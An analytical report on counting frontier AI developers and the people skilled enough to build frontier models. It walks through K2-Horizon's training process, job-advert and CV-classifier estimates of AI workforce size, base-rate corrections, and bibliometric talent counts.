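# How many organisations can build frontier AI, and how to estimate the number of people with the skills

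## What does it take to build a frontier model, and what exactly is being counted?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose measured capability is at or near the best at a given date. Today's frontier models are large language models, which are programs with billions of adjustable numbers (parameters). They first learn to predict text and then, with further training, to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. A frontier developer is an organisation that trains its own frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Many other companies adapt these models or resell access to them, but they don't count as frontier developers, however good their products are.

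Published figures for how many people have the skills to build a frontier model, and how many organisations could do it, differ mainly in whom they include, so we need to define these groups before comparing the figures.

### How developers make a frontier model

Developers rarely publish the data and decisions behind their models. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) is an unusually full account by a group at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence that released six models along with their training data, code and logs. The largest has 375 billion parameters. The team compares it mainly with other open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download), and it is weak on expert-level science questions, so it probably isn't a frontier model. But as far as outsiders can tell, it was built in much the same stages as the leading companies' models.

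The team first gathered web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers, then trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. About 10 trillion of the tokens in its training data were synthetic, meaning other models or programs generated them. Preparing this data takes engineers who can clean and sort many terabytes of text, and researchers who can use small experiments to work out which mixture of sources will help a big model.

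Pretraining comes next and uses most of the computing power. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters to reduce the prediction error, or loss. The K2 run took about 2 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, or FLOP, by a common rule of thumb (six operations per token for each parameter in use). No single chip can hold a model this large, so the team split each layer across the eight chips of a server and gave different servers different text to process. This requires people who know distributed computing well.

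A run like this costs too much to repeat, so researchers settle the main choices beforehand on small models. These tests often give weak evidence, so the choices also take judgment. The K2 Team had planned to process 67 million tokens between adjustments, and tried scaled-down versions of that figure on three small models. Halving it cut the training loss by 2.7 to 5.1 percent. On text that the models had not trained on, the gain was only 1.1 percent for one model and 0.4 percent for another, and the third got slightly worse. The team decided to halve the planned figure despite these mixed results.

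Other know-how comes only from running large jobs. Near step 199,555 of the large model's first phase, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run restarted from a copy saved at step 199,500, but the spike came back in almost the same place, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 failed there. Going back to step 196,000 got the run past that point. About a thousand steps later the problem returned, and the run restarted more than forty times from one saved copy before a rollback to step 200,000 fixed it. The team had deliberately put no limit on such loops, because an engineer who sees repeated failures at one step can suspect a bad saved copy and decide how far to go back. The large model needed 13.8 of these deeper rollbacks per 100,000 steps in its first phase. Four of the five smaller models needed 1.2 or fewer, so an engineer who has trained only small models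 may never have had to make that decision.

After pretraining, the team trained the model on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, which also taught it to handle much longer documents. The team then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks with a search engine, a simulated customer or a sandboxed computer, a program scores the result, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The team trained five specialist models this way, merged them into one, and used worked demonstrations to correct the remaining weaknesses. The scarce skill is building tasks and checkers that a model can't pass by cheating.

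Models are evaluated throughout this process, and interpreting the scores takes experience too. The 3.7-billion-parameter model once dropped about 28 points on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, with no matching jump in the loss, and had recovered by the next test. The last step is serving, which means running the finished model for users at an acceptable cost. The large K2 model takes up 706 GiB of memory. Storing most of its parameters at lower precision reduced that to 214 GiB and lowered its average score on three benchmarks by 0.74 points. People who are good at serving know a great deal about chips and number formats, and may never have designed a model.

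*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, uses "algorithmic insight" to mean techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. An insight can be in code, in a document or only in somebody's head. The report also notes that a stolen training recipe is of little use to anyone without the chips, data and engineers to use it. *K2-Horizon* is almost a test of that, since anyone can download the recipe but would still need to get the chips. Its logs record what the engineers did when the loss spiked, so some of this know-how is now public.

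### Four groups of people

Each group below sits, roughly, inside the one above it.

| Group | Who belongs | Just inside | Just outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI development workforce | Everyone whose job directly contributes to designing, training, adapting or deploying AI systems | A business analyst who helps a data science team develop an AI product | A business analyst who builds dashboards and has a general idea of machine learning |
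| Research-capable group | People who could implement and train a small modern language model from scratch and turn a research paper into working code | A doctoral student who has done both, once, on borrowed university chips | An engineer who fine-tunes downloaded models for a bank |
| Frontier-experienced group | People who have done technical work on training a frontier model inside a frontier developer | A researcher who chose training data for a frontier model in 2025 and then left for a start-up | An engineer who ran pretraining for a large model well behind the best of its day |
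| Research leaders | The few people who choose the research direction of a frontier developer and run its main training efforts | The person who decides what goes into the next big training run | The head of evaluation for that run |

The two business analysts come from *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026), which counts about 519,000 AI development workers in the United States. The paper classifies jobs by duties because job titles mislead. A role counts if it clearly contributes to the technical development of AI systems, even if it needs no specialised AI skills. The count therefore includes a project manager on an AI team but excludes a machine learning engineer who mostly writes mapping software.

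The best available test for the research-capable group comes from *How much technical talent is there?* (Schons, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026), which developed it to assess the staff of IT consultancies. A qualified person can build and train a model like GPT-2 (a 2019 OpenAI model, tiny by current standards), write working code from a description of a method, and find out why a training run went wrong. The test excludes people who mainly fine-tune existing models, data scientists who do analytics, and engineers who maintain machine learning systems without designing them. It does not require experience with a large cluster.

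Frontier experience is a cruder criterion, because it depends on where and when someone worked. It excludes the engineers who kept the K2 run going through its spikes if their model was behind the frontier, but includes a junior researcher who did a small piece of work on a leading model. Its advantage is that outsiders can count the people who meet it, even though they can't test what a company's engineers know.

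The difference between research leaders and other skilled staff is easier to see in a smaller project. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an account of how one team trained a language model after pretraining, lists Tuo Zhao as technical lead. He led the design of the whole pipeline and the order of its stages, and chose which experiments to run and which results to carry forward on a fixed compute budget. Other people led single stages. At a frontier developer, someone with Zhao's job would be a research leader, but most of the stage leads would not. This difference matters in practice. Schons and colleagues gave several consultancies a three-day research task and found that even the highly competent ones preferred an outside "vision holder" to set the goals and own the research direction.

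People with frontier experience all belong to the wider research-capable group, with one exception. Schons and colleagues exclude people who program chips for machine learning but don't design models, even though a frontier developer employs such people and could not train much without them. A count of researchers alone will therefore miss some engineers needed for a large training run.

### Three meanings of "can build"

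"How many organisations can build a frontier model?" could mean how many have done it, how many could do it within a year with their current staff and chips, or how many could do it if money were no obstacle.

Larkfield, an invented firm, has 120 technical staff, ten of whom used to train models at frontier developers. It owns computing capacity equal to that of 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or 4,000 H100-equivalents. Its best model is about as good as the leading models of eighteen months ago, which were then well ahead of anything Larkfield had.

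Larkfield has not built a frontier model, and it could not do so within a year unless its methods are far better than everyone else's. If each of its 4,000 chips manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and all of them spend a whole year training a single model, with no time left for experiments or customers, they perform about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is half of 10²⁶ FLOP, a level of estimated training compute that xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to exceed, in February 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. Real firms face similar gaps. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

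With unlimited money, Larkfield could probably build a frontier model, because it could rent or buy chips and its ten veterans know what a large run looks like and whom to hire. Governments can reason the same way. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the United States at about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China at 15 and the European Union at 5, and still argues that a partnership of mid-sized powers could feasibly produce frontier models. That claim is about pooled resources, so it can be true even if no member could build one with what it has today.

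"Money no obstacle" answers can't be added up across firms, though. Larkfield's plan relies on hiring people with frontier experience, as would every similar firm's. Ten firms might each be right that they could build a frontier model, even if there were only enough experienced people and chips for three to do it at once. Each answer should also specify a deadline, because a rich firm can train people if it has five years, but has to poach them if it has only one.

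### Why every count needs a date

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the training compute of frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. Better algorithms have also cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by about a factor of three a year. Together, these trends increase "effective compute", meaning compute adjusted for how well developers use it, about fifteenfold a year.

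At those rates, a team that could match the best model of late 2024 and has kept the same chips since would be short by a factor of 25 in raw compute by late 2026, even if it had adopted every improvement in method. If it had adopted none, the shortfall in effective compute would be 225-fold. These multiples are unreliable because they rest on rough averages, and the efficiency figure comes from language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023. But they would have to be far too high for the team to still be a frontier developer.

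By contrast, the number of models above a fixed compute threshold would rise even if the number of organisations at the frontier stayed the same, partly because one developer can release several models. The EU's AI Act puts extra requirements on general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category that includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above that threshold by the end of 2028. For a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI projects around 30 models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. A fixed threshold suits a law because developers need to know in advance whether a rule covers them, but it is little help in estimating how many rivals the leading developer has.

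Counts of people also go out of date. Someone who helped train the best model of 2022 and then left the field still has frontier experience by the definition above, though much of what they knew is now public or obsolete.

### The decisions that depend on the numbers

A developer has to judge how much competition to expect before it decides how fast to move and how much delay it can accept. To do that, it needs to know how many organisations could soon reach the frontier with the resources they already have. That number may be larger than the number already there.

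Someone at a frontier developer who finds a better way to train models has to decide whether to keep it secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list the chance of independent discovery and the state of the competition among the factors to weigh. The relevant count for this decision is the number of people who could make the same discovery. That might be the frontier-experienced group or the much larger research-capable group, depending on whether making the discovery requires a large cluster.

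Governments or companies that want an agreement on AI development have to decide whom it must include. A ten-year agreement may need quite different members from a twelve-month one, because over ten years a government or rich company that has never trained a large model could buy the chips and hire the people.

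## How many people build AI systems, judged from jobs and CVs?

*2017全球人工智能人才白皮书* (2017), a white paper by Tencent Research Institute and the Chinese recruitment platform BOSS Zhipin, put the number of people in AI worldwide at about 300,000, with 200,000 in industry and 100,000 in universities. The university figure includes more than 70,000 graduate students and only about 6,000 academics. For start-ups, the paper cites whole-company headcounts, such as 78,700 employees at 1,078 American firms, which must include many people who don't work on AI, such as salespeople and accountants. It also acknowledges that its databases were not a census and that gaps were filled by averaging neighbouring values. Another 2017 figure, reported by the NZ Herald, was about six times as high, at more than 1.9 million AI professionals worldwide. Tech Wire Asia's *A lack of talent could dampen China’s artificial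 intelligence dreams* traced that figure to LinkedIn's database.

Two studies from 2026 are much more careful about whom they count. Rathinam and Kinoshita used job adverts to estimate the size of the US AI development workforce, the widest of the four groups defined earlier. Schons and colleagues searched CVs for people in the research-capable group, but only at companies that offer machine learning consulting.

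### From job adverts to 519,000 workers

Rathinam and Kinoshita work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Their experts read job adverts and judged whether each job directly contributes to the technical development of AI systems, and whether it requires technical AI skills, such as experience with PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks. A job counted if it clearly contributed. If the contribution was doubtful, the job counted only if it clearly required the skills. A job that didn't contribute wasn't counted, whatever skills it required, so the count excludes an engineer who teaches AI development to clients.

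The experts labelled 1,023 adverts this way and found 230 AI development jobs. More than 60 rules then put rough labels on 50,000 adverts. Some rules looked for phrases such as "build machine learning pipelines", and others used a small language model's answer to a question. A simple statistical classifier trained on these rough labels then processed nearly 485 million US adverts from January 2010 to February 2026 and picked out 1.6 million, including 331,445 from 2025.

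The classifier was tested on another 108 hand-labelled adverts, 45 of them for AI development jobs. It found 43 of the 45 and wrongly accepted 7 of the other 63. (The published table swaps the sizes of the two classes, but its percentages only work with the sizes in the text.) This is a good result, but it doesn't show how many of the 1.6 million adverts it picked out are really for AI development jobs, because the test adverts came from a pool that had been deliberately topped up with adverts that mention AI or machine learning. The classifier must make mistakes far less often on ordinary adverts, such as those for nurses and lorry drivers, because at a rate of 7 in 63 it would have picked out about 54 million. But a test with only 63 adverts for other jobs can't show how much less often. If it wrongly accepts one ordinary advert in a thousand, that makes about 480,000 mistakes, or 30 percent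 of the 1.6 million.

To estimate how many people work in AI development, the paper multiplies the share of each occupation's adverts that were for AI development by the number of people employed in that occupation. About 52 percent of data scientist adverts were for AI development, so every 100,000 employed data scientists would add 52,000 to the total. For machine learning engineers the share was 94 percent. The total across all occupations was about 519,000 people in March 2026, or 0.3 percent of US employment.

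This assumes that AI development makes up the same share of an occupation's adverts as of its existing jobs. Rathinam and Kinoshita cite earlier work that supports this kind of assumption, but acknowledge that nobody has tested it directly for AI roles. There is good reason to doubt it in a fast-growing field. A hypothetical occupation has 100,000 workers, 10,000 of whom develop AI systems. Each year, a fifth of the workers in each group leave and employers advertise to replace them. The number of AI jobs also grows by 30 percent, while the number of other jobs stays flat. Employers will then post 5,000 adverts for AI jobs (2,000 replacements and 3,000 new positions) and 18,000 for the rest. AI jobs make up 22 percent of the adverts but only 10 percent of the workforce at the start of the year, so the method would give roughly twice the true number.

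Adverts for AI software jobs grew by 31.7 percent a year from 2015 to 2022, according to the *AI Talent Report* by the White House Council of Economic Advisers. US bachelor's and master's degrees in relevant subjects grew by a little over 8 percent a year, and doctorates by 2.9 percent. People who moved in from other fields filled some of the gap, but some of the adverts may never have led to a hire. Lightcast, which supplied the data for the 519,000 estimate, cautions in its *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology* that adverts measure recruitment marketing and are not the same as vacancies.

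Other errors push the estimate down. Lightcast's *Can Job Postings Data Track AI Demand?* notes that some firms retrain their own staff for AI work without advertising. The choice of years could bias the estimate in either direction, and Rathinam and Kinoshita don't state which years they used for each occupation's share. Adverts from 2025 alone would tend to overstate the AI share of existing jobs, for the reason above, while adverts from the whole period since 2010 could understate it, because many predate the growth in AI work.

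AI development jobs made up about 0.8 percent of all adverts in 2025, but only an estimated 0.3 percent of employment. If they made up 0.8 percent of employment, there would be about 1.4 million people in them, rather than 519,000. The two shares can differ even if the assumption holds within every occupation, because some occupations advertise much more per worker than others. The assumption is also weak for senior staff. Vice presidents of engineering and data managers make up a large part of the 519,000, though they are less prominent in the adverts, and what a few firms want from a new vice president may be a poor guide to what existing ones do. The estimate could plausibly be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

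The choice of definition makes a much bigger difference than that would. When Rathinam and Kinoshita applied the centre's older definition, which counted everyone in a list of AI-related occupations, they got nearly 28 million US workers, 54 times as many as the new method gives. The centre's public tool for tracking technology workers has since switched to the new method, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Updates to PATHWISE, our emerging technology talent tracking tool*. Anyone who compared the tool's old and new figures without reading the notes would mistake the change of method for a huge fall in the number of US AI workers.

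The 519,000 figure doesn't measure how many Americans are research-capable. Data scientists and data engineers are the largest occupations in the count, and many of them have never trained a language model from scratch. The figure is not a strict upper limit either, because a doctoral student may be able to train such a model without having a job in AI.

### Looking for researchers in 3.27 million CVs

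Schons and colleagues studied whether IT consultancies employ people who could do technical AI safety research. They screened 2,121 organisations and kept 403 that appeared to offer machine learning consulting, which together had 3,269,000 staff on LinkedIn. Seven very large companies, including Tata Consultancy Services and Accenture, employ about 80 percent of those staff. The study uses the word "consultancy" loosely and includes Yandex, Cohere, Scale AI, Cerebras and Mistral AI, which are better known for their own products or models. These five account for about a fifth of the qualified people in the final estimate.

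Three million CVs were too many to read by hand, so the study used a test set of 585. Two reviewers compared each CV with the definition of the research-capable group and accepted 153. They saw only what people had written about themselves, so "qualified" in this study means that two experienced readers judged a person's CV to fit the definition.

The study then selected six classifiers. Three were keyword filters that could run inside LinkedIn's search. One looked for terms such as "research scientist" and "interpretability" in CVs that mentioned machine learning. Another excluded CVs with words such as "customer", "management" or "leader", so it must have missed some qualified people. The other three were language models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4), used to judge from a CV whether its owner could design and implement complex neural networks from scratch.

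None of the six classifiers was very accurate by itself. Claude found 59 percent of the qualified people in the test set and correctly rejected 97 percent of the others. Gemini found 71 percent but correctly rejected only 83 percent. The published results for the filters appear to contain an error, because one of the chosen filters has no hits while a stricter version of it has 54. A statistical model combined the six classifiers, allowing for the fact that some tend to make the same mistakes. It found 79 percent of the qualified people (its sensitivity) and correctly rejected 92.6 percent of the others (its specificity).

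The language models processed only about 250,000 CVs, fewer than 8 percent of the total. For most of the giant firms, the authors had only the number of people who passed each keyword filter, so they simulated individual results to match those numbers. They then halved the estimates, based on a comparison at firms where they had both kinds of data.

The final estimate was 1,121 research-capable people in August 2025, with an 80 percent interval from 252 to 3,165. That is about one employee in 2,900. The method detected nobody at 126 of the 403 firms.

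### Why a good classifier fails on a rare skill

About 26 percent of the CVs in the test set belonged to qualified people. The combined classifier correctly identified 121 of them and wrongly accepted about 32 other people, so roughly four out of five people it flagged were qualified. The skill is about 760 times rarer among consultancy staff, if the final estimate is right. Running the classifier on all of them would have flagged 79 percent of the 1,121 qualified people, or about 890, and also 7.4 percent of everyone else, or about 242,000. Fewer than four in a thousand of the people flagged would have been qualified.

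The share of a population that has some property before anyone applies a test is called the base rate. When the base rate is very low, even a small error rate among everyone else produces more false positives than there are people to find. Epidemiologists meet this problem when they survey a population for a rare disease, and they correct for it with the Rogan–Gladen formula. If a share *p* of the population is qualified, the share that the test flags should be

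flagged share = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example above, the classifier flags 7.4245 percent of staff. Subtracting the 7.4 percent expected from false positives leaves 0.0245 percent, and dividing by 0.716 gives 0.034 percent, which is 1,121 people again. But this only works if we know the specificity almost perfectly. Schons and colleagues measured it on 432 unqualified CVs, so its standard error (the typical error due to chance in sampling the CVs) is about 1.26 percentage points. Across 3.27 million people, an error of that size amounts to about 41,000 false positives, or 37 times the number of people they were trying to count. The same flagged share would imply about 58,000 qualified people if the true specificity were one standard error higher, and about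 minus 57,000 if it were one standard error lower.

The error rates from the test set don't seem to carry over to real companies. Gemini wrongly flagged 17 percent of the unqualified people in the test set, but at Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consultancy with 41,000 staff, it flagged only 281 people, or 0.7 percent. With those numbers, the formula gives an impossible estimate of about minus 12,000 machine learning researchers at the firm. Missing CVs can't explain the gap. The authors discarded language model results if the number of CVs differed from LinkedIn's headcount by more than a factor of three, so the data must have covered at least a third of the staff, and 281 is only about 2 percent of a third.

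The test set probably had many more near misses than an ordinary company does, such as people who use machine learning at work but don't build models. If so, the combined classifier would produce far fewer than 242,000 false positives. Schons and colleagues would also have assumed that hits were wrong more often than they were, making their estimates too low at firms with many hits. They could have checked this by hand-rating a few hundred of the people the classifiers flagged at ordinary consultancies to see how often a hit was right.

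### How much depends on company size

Schons and colleagues used Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability that each employee was qualified, given the results of the six classifiers, rather than simply counting hits. This calculation needs a prior, an assumption about how common the skill is, made before looking at any CV. They set the prior by company size, and it strongly affects the estimate.

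| Company size | Share of staff assumed to qualify | Chance that a flagged person qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 10% | 54% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 5% | 36% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 1% | 10% |
| Over 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% |

The last column treats the six classifiers as a single test with the combined sensitivity and specificity. The full model assigns a higher probability of being qualified to someone whom all six flag, but it uses the same starting assumptions. On these figures, a CV from an 80-person firm is about fifty times as likely to belong to a qualified person as an identical CV from a 50,000-person firm.

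This is partly reasonable, because a small firm that sells machine learning is more likely to consist of specialists than a large company that also runs payroll systems. But the steps are abrupt, so when a company grows from 990 to 1,010 staff, its expected number of researchers falls from about 50 to about 10.

The influence of the priors is clearest where the classifiers found nothing. Supply Solutions, a Brazilian firm with 47,000 staff, has no recorded hits from any of the six classifiers, yet the study's estimate for it is 3. Some of the zeros at very large firms may be missing data. Cognizant, with 300,000 staff, has no recorded hits from any of the three language models, but those models read fewer than 300,000 CVs in the entire study.

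Tata Consultancy Services has the largest single estimate, at 87 people, with an 80 percent interval from 12 to 322. The top of that interval is 27 times the bottom. The ratio was about 22 for the prior alone, before the CV data were added. The CV data moved the estimate well below the 640 people that the prior implied, but did not reduce this ratio. Giant firms make up 401 of the 1,121 people and nearly half of the upper limit of 3,165.

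The interval for the total is also odd. The lower limits for small, medium, large and giant firms add up almost exactly to the lower limit for the total, and so do the upper limits. This suggests that the limits were summed firm by firm, which is only right if all the firms' errors go in the same direction at once. A wrong specificity would affect every firm in the same way, but mistakes about individual firms should partly cancel out, which would narrow the interval. However, the interval leaves out the bigger worry that the priors or the test set were badly unsuited to these companies.

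### What the method gives for known AI companies

Schons and colleagues also ran their method on companies where they had a good idea of the answer. The table compares some of the results with the estimates from the priors alone.

| Company | Staff on LinkedIn | Flagged by Claude, GPT-5 mini and Gemini | Expected from the prior alone | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 6,500 | 1,285, 1,330 and 1,803 | 65 | 237 |
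| OpenAI | 6,500 | 397, 454 and 845 | 65 | 96 |
| xAI | 3,000 | 69, 84 and 223 | 30 | 31 |
| Anthropic | 2,000 | No results | 20 | 9 |
| Cohere | 810 | No results | 40 | 43 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 67 | No results | 7 | 0 |

The estimate of nine research-capable people at Anthropic is absurdly low, which the paper acknowledges and explains in two ways. There were no language model results for the company, so the estimate relied on simulated ones, and the priors for consultancies don't suit a frontier developer, where far more of the staff are researchers.

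Only the second reason can explain the figure for OpenAI, since all three language models returned results there. An estimate of 96 would mean that only 1.5 percent of OpenAI's staff could train a model like GPT-2, which OpenAI itself made. The paper nevertheless lists OpenAI among the firms for which its method worked, because 96 is high compared with most consultancies. Claude's results alone, with the Rogan–Gladen correction and no prior, imply about 410 qualified people. The results from GPT-5 mini and Gemini imply a negative number, because both models flagged a smaller share of OpenAI's staff than of the unqualified people in the test set. Sparse CVs could also be part of the problem, since someone at a secretive company may list only an employer and a job title, which gives a classifier little information.

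Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, appears in the study twice, which helps to separate the two explanations. Its estimate was 43 without language model results and 45 with them, so the simulated data did no visible harm in this case. Both numbers are close to the prior of about 40 for a company of that size, as are the figure for xAI and the original figure for Anthropic, which the study later halved.

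The method's estimates were zero or close to it for companies such as Crocs and Coca-Cola, but this is weaker support for the method than it looks, because the low result was largely built in. The prior for companies outside AI was set separately at 0.01 percent, which is a tenth of the lowest prior for consultancies and a thousandth of the highest.

For these reasons, the estimate of 1,121 is a poor basis for precise planning. It is more likely to be too low than too high for specialist firms, where the classifiers flagged many people and the model discounted most of them. For the largest companies, the estimate is little more than an informed guess.

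### A test of actual work

CVs are weaker evidence of skill than observed work, so Schons and colleagues also ran a trial. They approached 97 organisations, more than half of them from outside the 403, and received 20 applications. Eight organisations took part in July and August 2025. Each had three days, with two people working full time, to implement a method that removes knowledge from a language model in stages, build it into existing code and report the results. Two machine learning researchers scored the submissions, mainly on technical correctness and the quality of the experiments.

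Five of the eight firms received at least a conditional recommendation for technical AI safety work. Three of those scored above 90 percent, and the other two between 50 and 70 percent. Two firms did the trial for free, and the others charged between $45 and $350 an hour.

These results show more reliably than any CV that some outside firms employ people capable of research. But a pass proves only that a firm has two such people. The eight firms had also volunteered and got through an interview, so their pass rate doesn't apply to consultancies in general.

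A staff member at METR, which evaluates AI models, had AI agents attempt the same task. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made eight attempts each, and all sixteen scored between 30 and 40 percent. The authors concluded that good consultancies could do research work that AI could not replace. Both models date from mid-2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so we can't tell from this comparison whether that is still true.

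### People with no advert and no profile

Both studies depend on what employers and workers put online. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for the Georgetown centre's workforce data warns that the data may leave out adverts and people without a digital presence. Rathinam and Kinoshita think this matters less in AI than elsewhere because the field is so technical and online. That is reasonable for ordinary American software jobs, but less so for people who work on AI for an intelligence agency, or who get every job through former colleagues and don't keep their profiles up to date.

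The gaps are probably larger outside the United States. Schons and colleagues searched only in English, found companies mainly through the business database Crunchbase, and acknowledge that LinkedIn covers some regions badly. Their figure also leaves out universities, most technology companies and nearly all frontier developers, where people capable of research are much more common. It is therefore neither a world total nor a sound basis for scaling up to one.

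The authors also say they could not systematically match CVs to people's papers or public code. Published work is better evidence of research skill than people's own descriptions of their skills, at least for people whose employers let them publish.

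## What do publication records show, and whom do they miss?

A bibliometric count estimates the number of people in a research field from their publications. Making one involves choosing a set of conferences or journals, listing every author, merging entries for the same person, and deciding how much someone must have published to be counted. Each step can greatly change the total.

### From papers to people

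AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences, so most counts start there. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) covers five leading conferences, which published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. One of the five, IJCAI, didn't meet in 2014, which exaggerates the growth a little. A rule such as "published at a leading conference this year" therefore includes about ten times as many papers as it did a decade earlier, because the field has grown, though the rule may also have become easier to satisfy.

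Selecting papers by topic can bring in irrelevant ones. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, looked for papers on generative AI by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer". A transformer is the type of neural network behind most language models, but it is also a piece of electrical equipment, so this kind of search can return power engineering papers that need to be removed. A deeper problem is that people disagree about what AI is. Mishra, Clark and Perrault (2020), in *Measurement in AI Policy*, summarise a Stanford workshop where participants struggled to agree even on who counts as an AI practitioner.

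The next step is to work out which names belong to the same person. A Wei Zhang who published from a university in 2023 and a W. Zhang who published from a start-up in 2025 may be one person or two. Counting one person twice makes the total too high, and merging two people into one makes it too low. These errors are more common for people with Chinese names, because many different names look the same in the Latin alphabet, and for people who change employer or surname, because they are harder to follow. Mishra and colleagues listed making automated analysis of authors' names more accurate as one of the field's open problems.

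Assigning authors and papers to employers causes similar problems. Strauss and colleagues assigned each author to a single institution and gave priority to the institutions they were studying, so someone with posts at both a small college and Google DeepMind would count as a Google DeepMind author. The Emerging Technology Observatory has to decide which subsidiaries' papers to include in a parent company's yearly publication count.

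The last choice is the threshold, which could be one paper, five papers or a number of citations. The think tank MacroPolo chose acceptance by a selective conference over citations. Its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* explains that this was partly because survey papers collect citations easily and groups of authors can agree to cite one another.

### MacroPolo and Element AI

MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) compares people who published at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences, in 2019 and 2022. For 2022, the team drew a random sample of 186 papers from the 2,671 that NeurIPS accepted, and looked up all 867 of their authors on LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources. (The methodology also gives the total as 2,761, but that doesn't match the 25.7 percent acceptance rate it lists.) The 2019 sample had 175 papers and 675 authors.

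The tracker measures where leading researchers studied and where they work, not how many there are, but its samples can be used to estimate the number roughly. The sampled 2022 papers had 4.7 authors on average, which implies about 12,500 authorships at the whole conference, compared with about 5,500 in 2019. The number of people is smaller because some wrote several papers. Part of the growth also came from NeurIPS accepting a larger share of submissions. Submissions rose by 57 percent, while accepted papers rose by 87 percent.

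MacroPolo describes these authors as roughly the top 20 percent of AI researchers. That figure is close to the conference's acceptance rate for papers, which can't rank people because some researchers submit ten papers and others never submit to NeurIPS. The tracker also has a "most elite" group, the authors whom NeurIPS chose to give talks. Their papers' share of submissions more than tripled, from 0.5 percent in 2019 to 1.8 percent in 2022, so the groups from the two years aren't equally selective.

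The tracker is more reliable on the question it was designed for. The share of these researchers with a first degree from China rose from 29 to 47 percent. Each sample has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 18-point rise.

Element AI, a Canadian software company, tried to count the whole field. According to VentureBeat (2019), its report found 22,400 people who had published at the top 21 AI conferences in 2018, 19 percent more than in 2017. The company's announcement, Element AI (2019), notes that the previous edition had covered only three conferences. It also reports that online searches found 36,524 people who described themselves as AI specialists in early 2019, up from 22,064 in the first edition. VentureBeat attributes this second figure to LinkedIn.

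A rise of 66 percent in about a year is hard to explain as growth in skill, since a doctorate alone takes longer than that. Some of the new specialists were probably existing programmers and statisticians who had updated their profiles. The counts also depend on the search terms. IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?* describes the first edition's 22,000 as researchers with PhDs. MobileSyrup reported that a stricter search in the same edition found only 6,138 experts. That search counted only people who named specific software such as Torch or Caffe, to exclude those who used "AI" as a buzzword. The same search today would miss most of the field, because newer tools have replaced both programs. Element AI (2020) then widened the method again to cover more technical roles, so the counts in the three editions aren't directly comparable.

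### Where the AI Index gets its numbers

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of AI statistics, gives a much larger figure. Its counts of "top AI authors and inventors" in 2025 add up to about 523,000 across 21 countries, including 220,520 in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. The report's counts don't include China, which publishes more AI papers than any other country.

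Stanford took these figures from Zeki, a British company that sells information about scientists and engineers. The report's appendix puts Zeki's total outside China at 658,000 and lists the same 21 countries, but the country figures add up to 135,000 fewer, and Stanford HAI doesn't explain the difference. Zeki includes only people with a record of producing something new in AI, by contributing to research, data repositories or new models. That is much broader than "author", and "top" seems generous for a group this large.

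Zeki's totals have also changed. Zeki Research (2024) described a dataset of 140,000 top AI scientists and engineers in February 2024. Fourteen months later, Zeki Data's *US Sets Off Major Global Shift of Top AI Talent* (2025) referred to the "Top 800,000 Talent in AI". The field can't have grown nearly sixfold in that time, so the company must have changed whom it includes or found many people it had missed. Zeki Data's *Frontier AI Moneyball Reveals New Generation of Talent* uses a far narrower group, comparing a "Frontier AI cohort" of 2,000 people with 30,000 others.

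People also leave the Zeki data more slowly than they leave the field. If someone's career record has no end date for their latest job, Zeki assumes they still have that job. This stops the count from dropping when people are slow to update their profiles, but someone who wrote one AI paper in 2013 and then became a teacher could still appear among the 2025 authors and inventors.

The American company Diffbot used software to search the web for people with machine learning expertise. Xconomy's *Diffbot's A.I. Engine Draws Global Map of Machine Learning Expertise* reports that it found 720,325 worldwide, including 221,592 in the United States. The American figure is within half a percent of Zeki's for 2025, but this agreement means little, because Diffbot did its count several years earlier and counted people with a skill, while Zeki counts people who have produced something.

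### Authors who have never trained a large model

None of these figures is a count of the research-capable group, meaning people who could train a small language model from scratch. Many authors are still students. MacroPolo recorded whether each author in its sample was in graduate school, and one accepted paper was enough to put a student in its "top tier". Some of those students could easily train such a model, but others may have contributed only a dataset or a proof to a paper with six authors.

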